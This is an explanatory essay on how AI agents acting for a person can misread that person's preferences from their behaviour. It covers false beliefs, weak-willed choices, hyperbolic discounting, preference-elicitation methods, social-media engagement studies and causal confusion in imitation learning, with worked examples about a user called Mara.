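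This assumption rules out the anti-rational planner and the fixed habit, and it removes much of the remaining ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, under a closely related model of noisy choice, an observer can recover a person's reward up to a constant by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Skalse and Abate showed that under Boltzmann rationality one environment is enough to rank all possible policies correctly, as long as the agent then acts in that same environment.

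These results also assume that the observer knows what the person expects each action to lead to and how heavily they discount the future. Researchers usually meet the first condition by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Some such assumption is necessary because choices provide too little information to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate. By Rawat and Rust's count, a full description of someone's choices between two options in each of ten situations contains 10 independent numbers, while those three unknowns together contain 211.

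If Mara has the false belief about B's bag, an agent that assumes her beliefs are accurate will reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose β is 0.1 per pound. A person who knew that both fares included a bag, and had no liking for A, would pay £30 more for A with probability 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. A person to whom A was worth an extra £40 would do so with probability 73%. One booking therefore favours the explanation that Mara likes A by about 15 to 1. Twelve bookings favour it by more than 100 trillion to 1, although she has no liking for A. Noisy rationality allows for occasional slips but not for a mistake that Mara makes every time, so an agent that relies on it will treat that mistake as a firm preference.

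Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors matter in general. They measured the distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, by how badly an agent could do by pursuing one when the other was correct. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the consequences a person expects, the inferred reward can be 0.5 from the true one. If the inferred reward was right for the original environment but the consequences of actions then change, the distance can reach 1. In a later paper on people whose preferences are inconsistent over time, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), they found that behaviour may not reveal even the best policy.

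These are worst cases. They show that no guarantee is possible, but an agent might still do well on the choices people ordinarily make. Skalse and Abate themselves cite experiments in which more accurate models of human error led to more accurate rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, a system that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16% to 24%. It is reasonable to assume that people have roughly accurate beliefs about roads they drive every day, but less reasonable to assume the same about the baggage terms of an airline they have never flown with.

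Even when a person's goal is known, their past choices may not reveal their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered AI agents that act optimally towards a goal the observer can measure. In one example, a medical system has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two beliefs about cause and effect fit everything the system has done so far, but they favour different treatments for the new patients. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some options but does not always determine what the agent will do.

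If the goal is known, however, choices can reveal a good deal about beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Using that assumption and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers used where players served to infer what they expected to happen next, and attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. An agent booking Mara's flights cannot assume her goal in advance, because it still needs to find out whether she cares about the airline or the bag.

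## Weak-willed choices and why they look like any others in the record

Mara plans each morning to cook dinner, but on 20 of the 30 evenings in her log she ordered a takeaway instead. She may have had all the facts, unlike someone who is wrong about an airline's baggage terms. She knew what the meal would cost and that there was food in the fridge. If she also thought, as she ordered, that cooking would be better, the order was a weak-willed choice, which is a choice that goes against the person's own judgement at the time about what is best.

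### Whether anyone acts against their own judgement

The British philosopher R. M. Hare denied that people ever freely act against their own judgement of what they ought to do. He thought that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves doing it whenever one can, so people's free choices reveal what they think best. If he was right, a log of Mara's choices would also be a log of her judgements, which would greatly help a defender of behavioural matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that Hare treated apparent exceptions as cases where the person either was psychologically unable to resist or was only repeating what others thought the person ought to do.

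These explanations do not seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin, another British philosopher, described taking two segments of an ice-cream pudding when there was one for each diner. He gave in to temptation, perhaps against his principles, but calmly and without losing control. Even if Hare were right, an agent would still need to know which takeaways Mara could have resisted, and her log does not record that.

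Donald Davidson's 1970 definition has shaped most later work. By this definition, a person is weak-willed if they intentionally do one thing while believing they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. To explain how this is possible, Davidson distinguished judging that one's reasons, taken together, favour an action from concluding outright that the action is better. A detective can see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, Mara can see that her reasons, taken together, favour cooking without concluding that cooking is better. She is irrational not to draw that conclusion, but she does not contradict herself.

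Critics think people can go further than this. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who has drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says that it would be best to abstain but that he is drinking anyway, and he seems firm in that judgment. This dispute matters little for a surrogate agent, since on either view Sam's drinking is a poor guide to what he thinks he should do.

### Broken resolutions and unwanted desires

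Other philosophers doubt that weakness of will has much to do with judgement. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) defines it in terms of resolutions, which are intentions that people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. A weak-willed person unreasonably drops a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who changes restaurants on a whim is only fickle. If someone resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and then drinks after one, that is not weakness of will either, because persisting would be unreasonable.

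*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes two people with the same addiction who always give in to it. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. The other has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. A log of doses would be identical for the two. Frankfurt's theory is about free will rather than weakness, but it suggests another way to pick out the choices that a surrogate agent should not copy, namely those that come from a desire the person does not want to act on.

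The theories disagree about particular cases. Holton imagines a man who is convinced by every argument for giving up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to do so. He is weak-willed by Davidson's definition but not by Holton's. On Frankfurt's theory it depends on whether he minds being moved by his desire for meat, and he apparently does not. The same disagreement could arise over Mara's orders:

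| What happened that evening | Davidson | Holton | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought she ought to cook, but had never resolved to and was content to follow her craving | Weak-willed | Not weak-willed | Not weak-willed |
| She had resolved to cook, but the craving persuaded her that a takeaway was best, and she was content to follow it | Not weak-willed | Weak-willed | Not weak-willed |
| She had made no resolution and thought a takeaway was best because it was late, but hated being moved by a craving | Not weak-willed | Not weak-willed | Weak-willed |

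Each of these evenings adds the same entry to the log. A developer who wanted to leave weak-willed choices out of the training data would therefore first need a theory of weakness of will, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Cohen and Handfield (2010) argue in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* that some weak-willed behaviour, as in the second row, does not go against the person's better judgement. Ordinary usage does not settle the question either. Holton and May ran experiments on how people apply the term and concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that several factors affect its use and that Holton's earlier account was not quite right.

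### Why plans give way

Psychologists and economists have a standard model of how someone can sincerely plan one thing and then do another. It is called hyperbolic discounting, and *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the formula as

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k is how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. Suppose that k is 1 per day and that someone can have either a reward of 40 or a reward of 100 that arrives two days later.

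| Time until the smaller reward | Value now of the 40 | Value now of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 40 / 6 = 6.7 | 100 / 8 = 12.5 |
| 12 hours | 40 / 1.5 = 26.7 | 100 / 3.5 = 28.6 |
| 8 hours | 40 / 1.33 = 30 | 100 / 3.33 = 30 |
| None | 40 / 1 = 40 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 |

Five days ahead, the person plans to wait for the larger reward. Eight hours before the smaller reward is due, the person values the two equally, and then takes the smaller one when it arrives. The only thing that has changed about the rewards is how near they are.

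Economists more often assume exponential discounting, V = Ae^(−kD), which cannot produce this switch. Under that formula, the larger reward is worth 2.5e^(−2k) times as much as the smaller one no matter how far away the two are, so a person who plans to wait will wait.

In practice, people often do switch. In the experiment reported in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter. Ainslie, a psychiatrist whose work established the hyperbolic model, says other animals do the same. The exact curve matters less, because *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) shows that a simpler model, which gives extra weight only to the present, predicts the same kind of reversal.

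This simpler model also covers unpleasant tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, consider a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off. If future costs count for 80% of present ones, then in February the seven hours count as 5.6 and the eight as 6.4, so the earlier date looks better. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so the later date looks better.

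These models describe what people choose, but not what they think of their choices. Someone who takes the 40 may still believe it would be better to wait, which makes the choice weak-willed in Davidson's sense. Or, as Holton points out, their judgement may have shifted along with their desires. He would still call them weak-willed if they had broken a resolution.

The formula also does not show whether the earlier or the later valuation is right. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that it is hard to say what makes such a person better off, because the person's preferences at different times conflict. They think the natural standard in most situations is what the person would want from a long-run perspective. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but an agent that adopts it sides with the person making the plan against the same person who later has to carry it out.

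### Foreseeing the temptation

People who discount in this way may not know that they do. A naive person expects to keep to today's plan and is repeatedly surprised. A sophisticated person correctly predicts that they will want something different when the time comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are a mixture of the two.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch. Alice is naive. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and stops there instead. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

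Beth's lunch is the one she planned, but an agent that copied her route when collecting lunch for her could still go wrong. Her detour around the doughnut shop makes sense only for someone the doughnuts would tempt. The agent could walk straight past the shop, so the detour would make its trip longer for no benefit.

When the reward comes immediately and the cost comes later, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people who foresee their own weakness give in sooner than naive people, who don't. A person saving a treat for Saturday may realise that they will eat it on Friday anyway. Waiting on Thursday then gains them less, so they may eat it on Thursday, and once they foresee that, Wednesday becomes tempting too. A naive person would hold out for longer, believing they could wait until Saturday. An agent therefore cannot assume that someone who no longer makes plans to resist now approves of giving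 in, because they may only have learned to expect it.

### Mara's takeaways

Mara seems to be mostly naive, since she makes the same plan every morning after weeks of breaking it. Suppose a takeaway at seven in the evening is worth 40 to her when she is tired and 30 when she isn't. The benefits of cooking, such as feeling better and having more money, are worth 100 but arrive two days later. At seven in the morning, with k at 1 per day, cooking is worth 28.6 and a takeaway on a tired evening is worth 26.7, so she plans to cook. At seven in the evening, cooking is worth 33.3, so she orders a takeaway on the 20 evenings when she is tired and cooks on the other 10.

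Imagine another user, Tom, whose preferences do not change during the day. A home-cooked dinner is always worth 33.3 to him, and a takeaway is worth 40 when he is tired and 30 when he is not. If he is tired on the same 20 evenings as Mara, his log is identical to hers. He has made no plan to cook and does not regret his orders, so an agent that orders his takeaways serves him well.

If the log doesn't mark the tired evenings, a clone that picks the most likely option will order a takeaway for both of them every night, including the 10 nights when they would have cooked. It will match 20 of the 30 evenings, or 67%. An agent that acts on Mara's morning plans would have groceries delivered instead of ordering a takeaway, and would match only 10. The clone scores twice as high only because the log contains her orders and not her plans.

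If Mara's calendar app recorded each morning's plan as an entry, the log would contain 30 plans to cook, 10 evenings of cooking and 20 orders, so entries for cooking would outnumber orders 40 to 20. Neither count is a good measure of what she wants. A plan takes a few seconds to make and commits her to nothing, while an order at least costs her money. An agent would have to decide how much weight to give each, and it could not work that out from the entries.

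### When the plan is the mistake

A person's judgement can be worse than the desire that defeats it. Philosophers often discuss Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but fails to do it. Huck's judgement rests mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, who owns Jim, and leaves out his own affection for Jim. An agent that acted on Huck's considered judgement would hand Jim over.

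The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives a less dramatic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. But the work does not suit her talents, and if she quit on impulse, she would be doing what she has most reason to do. Arpaly holds that a person's best judgement is just another belief, which can be wrong while their feelings respond to good reasons. In *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she adds that following one's best judgement is sometimes significantly irrational when acting against it would be only trivially so.

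Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, however well her choice turns out, because she acts against her own conclusion about what to do. That may be a fair criticism of her reasoning, but an AI agent deciding whether to renew her enrolment needs to know whether staying or leaving would be better for her. It could help her leave without acting against any conclusion of its own.

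Mara's plan to cook might be like Emily's plan to finish. Perhaps Mara grew up hearing that takeaways were lazy, and she makes the plan out of guilt. On the 20 evenings when she orders, she might spend the time talking to her sister, which she values far more than cooking. An agent that reliably held her to her morning plan would then deprive her of those conversations on the grounds that the plan was her better judgement.

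How often someone makes a choice does not show whether they endorse it, meaning that they stand by it on reflection. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three episodes in which someone ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided the doughnuts. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants also thought so. The participants' result is within the margin of error of an even split, and there was no real diner whose preference could be used to check their answers. Still, if people simply assumed that the most frequent choice was the preferred one, nearly all of them should have picked the doughnut shop.

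Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. The smoker's log might contain thousands of choices they would take back, whereas Huck acts against his own judgement in protecting Jim and may never regret it.

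## Methods for telling weak-willed choices from endorsed ones

A log of someone's takeaways or cigarettes does not show which ones they regret, so an AI acting for them needs other evidence. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to get it. Most collect information that behavioural records usually omit, such as a choice the person made at a different time or their opinion of a past choice.

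### Moving both options into the future

Someone who takes a small reward now instead of a larger one later may be giving in to temptation, or may simply think the larger one isn't worth the wait. A standard test adds the same delay to both options. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) gives an example in which a person chooses between $100 now and $150 in a year, and then between $100 in three months and $150 in 15 months. Neither reward in the second choice is immediate, so there is little temptation. Taking the $100 in the first choice but the $150 in the second fits the pattern that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

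Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, points out that a rational person might do the same if they were unsure the money would arrive. Suppose the company that promised the money is equally likely to be sound or shaky. A sound company always pays, while a shaky one has a 50% chance of failing in each three-month period.

| Option | Chance that the company survives to pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
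| $100 now | 100% | $100 |
| $150 in a year | 53% | $80 |
| $100 in three months | 75% | $75 |
| $150 in 15 months | 52% | $77 |

On these figures, a person who feels no temptation should take the $100 in the first choice and the $150 in the second. They would also keep to that plan. If the company is still in business after three months, it is probably sound, and the $150 due a year later has an expected value of $103, which still beats $100 immediately. Someone giving in to temptation would switch to the $100 at that point.

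A better test is to have the person choose between the same two rewards twice, once well in advance and again when the earlier reward is due. Even then, the person might switch only because they learned something in the meantime.

### Offering a way to commit

Temptation and uncertainty also give people different attitudes to restrictions. People who expect to be tempted may want to remove the tempting option in advance, for instance by keeping no junk food at home or going to a casino without their credit cards. By contrast, people who are unsure what will happen have a reason to keep their options open.

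In an experiment, Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one that they could have only if a promotional website published their name and favourite Starbucks drink. Participants could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website, and all the vouchers arrived on the same schedule. One group could wait for free. In a second group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1, and in a third, choosing at once reduced it by the same amount.

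| Group | Chose the private voucher at once | Chose the public voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Participants who feared the extra $2 would tempt them later could lock in the private voucher, and 10% of the third group gave up $1 to do so. In the second group, 14% gave up $1 to wait. Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains people's privacy choices better than temptation does.

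The evidence for this is fairly weak. The two percentages represent 12 and 17 people, and chance could easily produce such a difference. Cofone gives more weight to the 61% who waited when choosing at once cost money, but in that case waiting also got them a bigger voucher. In the same group, 35 people took a $6 public voucher at once when they could have had $7 for the same disclosure a week later. They presumably wanted to get it over with, and some of the 12 may have wanted that too.

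A commitment test can also miss temptation. Naive people expect to keep to their plans, so they see no reason to pay for a restriction. Their refusal does not show that they endorse what they later do.

### Fitting a model of how someone plans

Researchers can build possible weaknesses into a model of how people plan, then use the model to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Evans and colleagues did this for two people looking for lunch. Naive Alice set out for a vegetarian café but stopped for doughnuts, while sophisticated Beth took a detour to avoid them.

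Their program considers many possible diners. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate and a tendency to make random errors. Each is also consistent, naive or sophisticated. The program calculates how likely each diner would be to take the observed route, and combines this with how plausible that diner was to begin with:

P(diner | route) ∝ P(route | diner) × P(diner).

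A simplified calculation shows how Alice's route limits what the café could be worth to her. Suppose she starts five steps from the doughnut shop, the café is two steps beyond it, doughnuts are worth 40 to her, and the discount rate k is 1 per step. If the café is worth V, she sets out for it only if V/8 is more than 40/6, so V must be above 53. She gives in at the shop only if V/3 is less than 40, so V must be below 120. The café is therefore worth more to her than the doughnuts, but less than three times as much. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, which makes it less likely that she wanted doughnuts all along.

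Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants had seen the diner choose the café twice before and knew that the diner was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

Another 71 people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. Some thought that Alice did not know the nearer branch was open, or that she preferred the other one. Some thought Beth had been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program's three most likely explanations for each route matched the participants', and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation.

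The method therefore depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the person. It can also find only the weaknesses its designers included. Agreement with human observers cannot confirm its explanations, because the diners were invented.

Observing more behaviour would not always help to tell weak-willed choices from endorsed ones. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership that costs 1 to buy. Exercising one step later costs 16 and brings benefits worth 30 a step after that. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 per step, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the time of purchase, so a naive person buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

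A sophisticated person would foresee skipping the gym and so would never join. Someone who got no benefit from exercise would not join either, and if a friend gave them both memberships, neither would go. Their behaviour is the same, although only the first might be grateful to a friend who dragged them to the gym.

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour may not reveal the best policy for someone with inconsistent preferences. Their proof covers every kind of discounting except exponential, and it holds even with unlimited observations and partly random choices. It is also unclear what "best" means when a person's preferences change over time. In the example, the best policy could be to exercise, as the person wanted before joining, or to go home, as they want now. The proof applies to inference from behaviour alone, so it leaves open what an agent could learn by asking.

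### Separating impulse from reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might take this as a reason to refill it, but the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

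Their model applies the same idea to social media. It divides a user into an impulsive system 1, which reacts to the current post, and a reflective system 2, which looks ahead. After each post, system 1 carries on to the next with probability p, whatever system 2 would prefer. System 2 still wants another post with probability q. Each post is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and reading it uses time that would otherwise have been worth W. For someone who uses the platform, the averages for one session are

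length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

In the formula for length, the first term counts the posts that the user wanted to read, and the second counts those they read only because they could not stop. Two users can have sessions of the same length and get very different amounts out of them. If v is 3 and W is 1:

| User | q | p | Posts wanted | Unwanted posts | Session length | Value of session |
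|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad eater | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Crisp eater | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If a platform makes its posts harder to resist, the crisp eater's sessions will grow longer but become less valuable to the user. When sessions average 15 posts, they are worth nothing to the user, and any further increase will make the user quit. The platform's engagement data will show a steady rise and then a drop to zero.

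A platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether a user endorses the time they spend or stays out of weak will, so Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveys. The platform could ask people after each session how satisfied they were, and check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. It could also ask how much time they had wanted to spend.

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and their model does not test this assumption. It is reasonable for someone who can't stop scrolling, but it would be a poor assumption for Emily, whose restlessness was a better guide than her considered plan to finish her doctorate.

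### Asking people afterwards

What people say they want can differ from what holds their attention. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would respond, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

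On average, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets, and they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for politics. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

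Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from including fewer tweets from the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards opponents. People may endorse some of their biases on reflection, in which case asking them will not remove those biases. However, the feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the algorithm, so users had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

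Some kinds of behaviour fit people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the X feeds of 715 American users. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts users followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm favoured.

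Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. These figures are rough because they come from only 149 people. An agent choosing what its principal reads should probably learn more from reposts than from replies. But a person may fully endorse replying to argue with a post without wanting to see more posts like it.

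Return visits might also be better evidence of what people endorse than long sessions, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective system decides whether to open the app. In an earlier version of the Twitter audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention a recommender system built on this idea. But people also open apps without thinking.

### Testing Mara's takeaway habit

Mara and Tom order takeaways on the same 20 tired evenings, but only Mara plans to cook. On one of those evenings, an agent could ask each of them to choose dinner for the next day, assuming they will be just as tired. With the same numbers as before, Mara would choose to cook, because tomorrow's takeaway is worth 40/2 = 20 to her and cooking is worth 100/4 = 25. Tom would choose another takeaway, because his preferences do not depend on how far ahead he chooses. The question has to mention tiredness.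 Otherwise, someone might choose cooking only because they expected to be rested.

Each morning, the agent could also offer to block the delivery app until midnight for £1. Tom would refuse, and Mara probably would too, because she expects to cook anyway. She might accept once she had learned to predict when she would order.

The morning after Tom or Mara places an order, the agent could ask whether they are glad they did. Tom would say yes and Mara would probably say no. But by then the pleasure of the meal is over and some of its downsides are still to come, so Mara might judge the order more harshly than she would have at eight the previous evening.

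| Test | Mara, if she gives in to temptation | Mara, if she plans to cook out of guilt | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tomorrow's dinner | Cooking | Cooking | Takeaway |
| Pay £1 to block the app | No | No | No |
| Glad about last night's order? | No | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the orders serve Mara well because they give her time with her sister. But guilt can produce the same plans and regrets as temptation. The agent would learn from these tests that Mara is unlike Tom, but it would need to ask what she does with those evenings before deciding whether to help her cook.

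### Discarding choices made under suspect conditions

Economists have proposed ignoring some of a person's choices based on evidence about how the person made them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by its set of options and an ancillary condition, which may affect what a person chooses but which an evaluator does not treat as relevant to which option is better. Examples include the time of the choice, a default option, and an arbitrary number the person has just seen. An economist can discard choices made under suspect conditions. Option x then ranks above option y if, roughly, the person never picks y in the remaining choices when x is available.

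In the morning, Mara chooses to cook dinner that evening, but by evening she is tired and chooses a takeaway. If an economist counts both choices, neither dinner ranks above the other. If the economist counts only one, the dinner Mara chose at that time ranks higher.

Somebody therefore has to decide which conditions are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel note that choosing in advance might protect people from lapses of self-control, or it might make them undervalue a reward that they can appreciate properly only in the moment. They conclude that choice patterns alone cannot settle the matter. Some cases are easier, since few people would defend a choice that depended on an arbitrary number. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest excluding choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person.

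Where no such reason exists, their framework lets an economist keep the conflicting choices and reach no verdict. Mara's agent has less freedom, because if it does nothing at seven in the evening, she will order for herself. It could ask her, but she would then be answering under one of the two disputed conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that the conditions of a choice should stay separate from its options when someone else takes over the decision. If "a takeaway chosen in the morning" and "a takeaway chosen in the evening" counted as different options, Mara's choices would no longer conflict. But "a takeaway chosen by the agent" would then be a third option, which does not appear in her record, so the agent could not use her past choices as a guide.

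### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

Many economists discard some of a person's choices in the hope that the rest will show what the person truly prefers. They treat departures from standard theories of rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, arguing that it implicitly assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped within an outer psychological layer.

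Suppose Mara tends to order whichever dish the delivery app lists first. An AI agent might try to work out what she would order if the order of the list didn't influence her. But she may have no settled ranking of the dishes, and correcting for the list's order would not give her one.

The objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who take guidance from choices without assuming any underlying objectives. *The Econ within or the Econ above* instead defends the search for purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defense therefore does not need a perfect reasoner inside the person.

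A surrogate agent can avoid much of this dispute by using the corrections its principal actually makes. If Mara says on Tuesday morning that she wishes she had not ordered a takeaway on Monday, the agent can act on her judgement about that order without a theory of what a fully rational Mara would want. Her corrections may still conflict. She might tell the agent at eight in the morning to stop ordering takeaways and at seven in the evening to order one. She may have no deeper preference that settles which instruction the agent should follow.

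## Causal confusion: copying what accompanied a choice and not its reason

A clone can go wrong even if the person stands by every choice in the record. It may learn to predict the choices from something that merely accompanied them, and then rely on that when it acts. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this problem in systems that learn to drive, play games and control simulated robots.

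### The brake light

In the paper's main example, two clones learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Clone A receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and clone B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both clones predict the recorded braking well, but only B can drive. A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after somebody brakes, so A does not brake for a pedestrian.

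The extra information made clone A worse. Braking usually lasts for many frames of video, so the driver is braking in almost every frame where the light is on. A clone can predict braking in those frames from the light without using the pedestrian.

The mistake is to confuse two probabilities. The first, p(choice | situation), is how often the person made the choice when the situation came up. In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. The second, p(choice | do(situation)), is how often the person would make the choice if someone else brought the situation about. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would brake no more than usual, so p(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's ordinary rate of braking.

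Behavioural cloning estimates the first probability. But once a clone is driving, its own actions affect which situations come up, and the old connection between the light and the pedestrian no longer holds. The clone therefore needs the second probability to drive safely. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a clone that gets the second probability right everywhere must have identified the true causes of the driver's actions.

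### Why held-out choices hide the problem

In recordings held back for testing, the human is still driving, so the light still accompanies the braking and clone A passes. It may even score higher than B, because the light helps predict the braking.

de Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Dequan Wang and others, who trained two clones to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One received the car's recent path as well as the current view from above, and the other received only the current view.

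| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with history predicted the held-out driving better than the one without it, but drove only about half as far and had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions. Wang's team did not attribute this to causal confusion, and the counts of interventions and collisions varied a lot. Small errors that accumulate over a drive could also have contributed. Still, the better predictions suggest that history was not simply useless.

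de Haan and colleagues also created the problem on purpose. They took two standard control tasks, getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), along with three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to what the clone received. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Without the number, they approached the expert's score as they got more demonstrations. With it, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clones with the number predicted held-out actions better and played worse.

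Causal confusion can arise without a planted false cue. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that a clone trained on ordinary Pong played badly when the researchers covered the score display, which has no bearing on where to move the paddle. A clone trained with the score hidden played well whether or not the score was visible.

### Mara's starred emails

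Mara answered 20 of the 50 emails in her log. Suppose she stars a message when she decides to answer it and writes the reply later. The rule "answer if starred" then matches all 50 of her decisions. A clone that learns this rule from 40 of the emails will get all 10 right when tested on the rest.

When the agent takes over Mara's inbox, new messages arrive without stars because she is no longer reading them and deciding which to answer. The agent therefore answers none of them. If the next 50 emails are like the last 50, it will match the decisions she would have made on 30 and miss the 20 that needed a reply.

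In the log, Mara answered every starred message, so p(answer | star) is 1. But if a colleague had starred messages at random before she saw them, she would presumably have answered 40% of those, the same share as of all her mail. So p(answer | do(star)) is 0.4.

A second clone, which never receives the stars, might go by the sender and the subject and match 45 of the 50 logged decisions. A developer who picks the clone with the higher match rate will choose the wrong one:

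| Clone | Matches in the log | Matches on the next 50 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers starred messages | 50 | 30 |
| Goes by sender and subject | 45 | 45 |

Most people would spot the problem with stars. But email accounts contain many other traces of decisions, such as folders, read markers and calendar entries made after the person agreed to a meeting, and a developer may not know which of these came before the decision and which came after.

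### Copying the previous action

The most common false cue may be the person's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a recording might show a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A clone that always repeats the previous action will predict every moment of the recording correctly except the one when the driver starts to move, but on the road it will never move.

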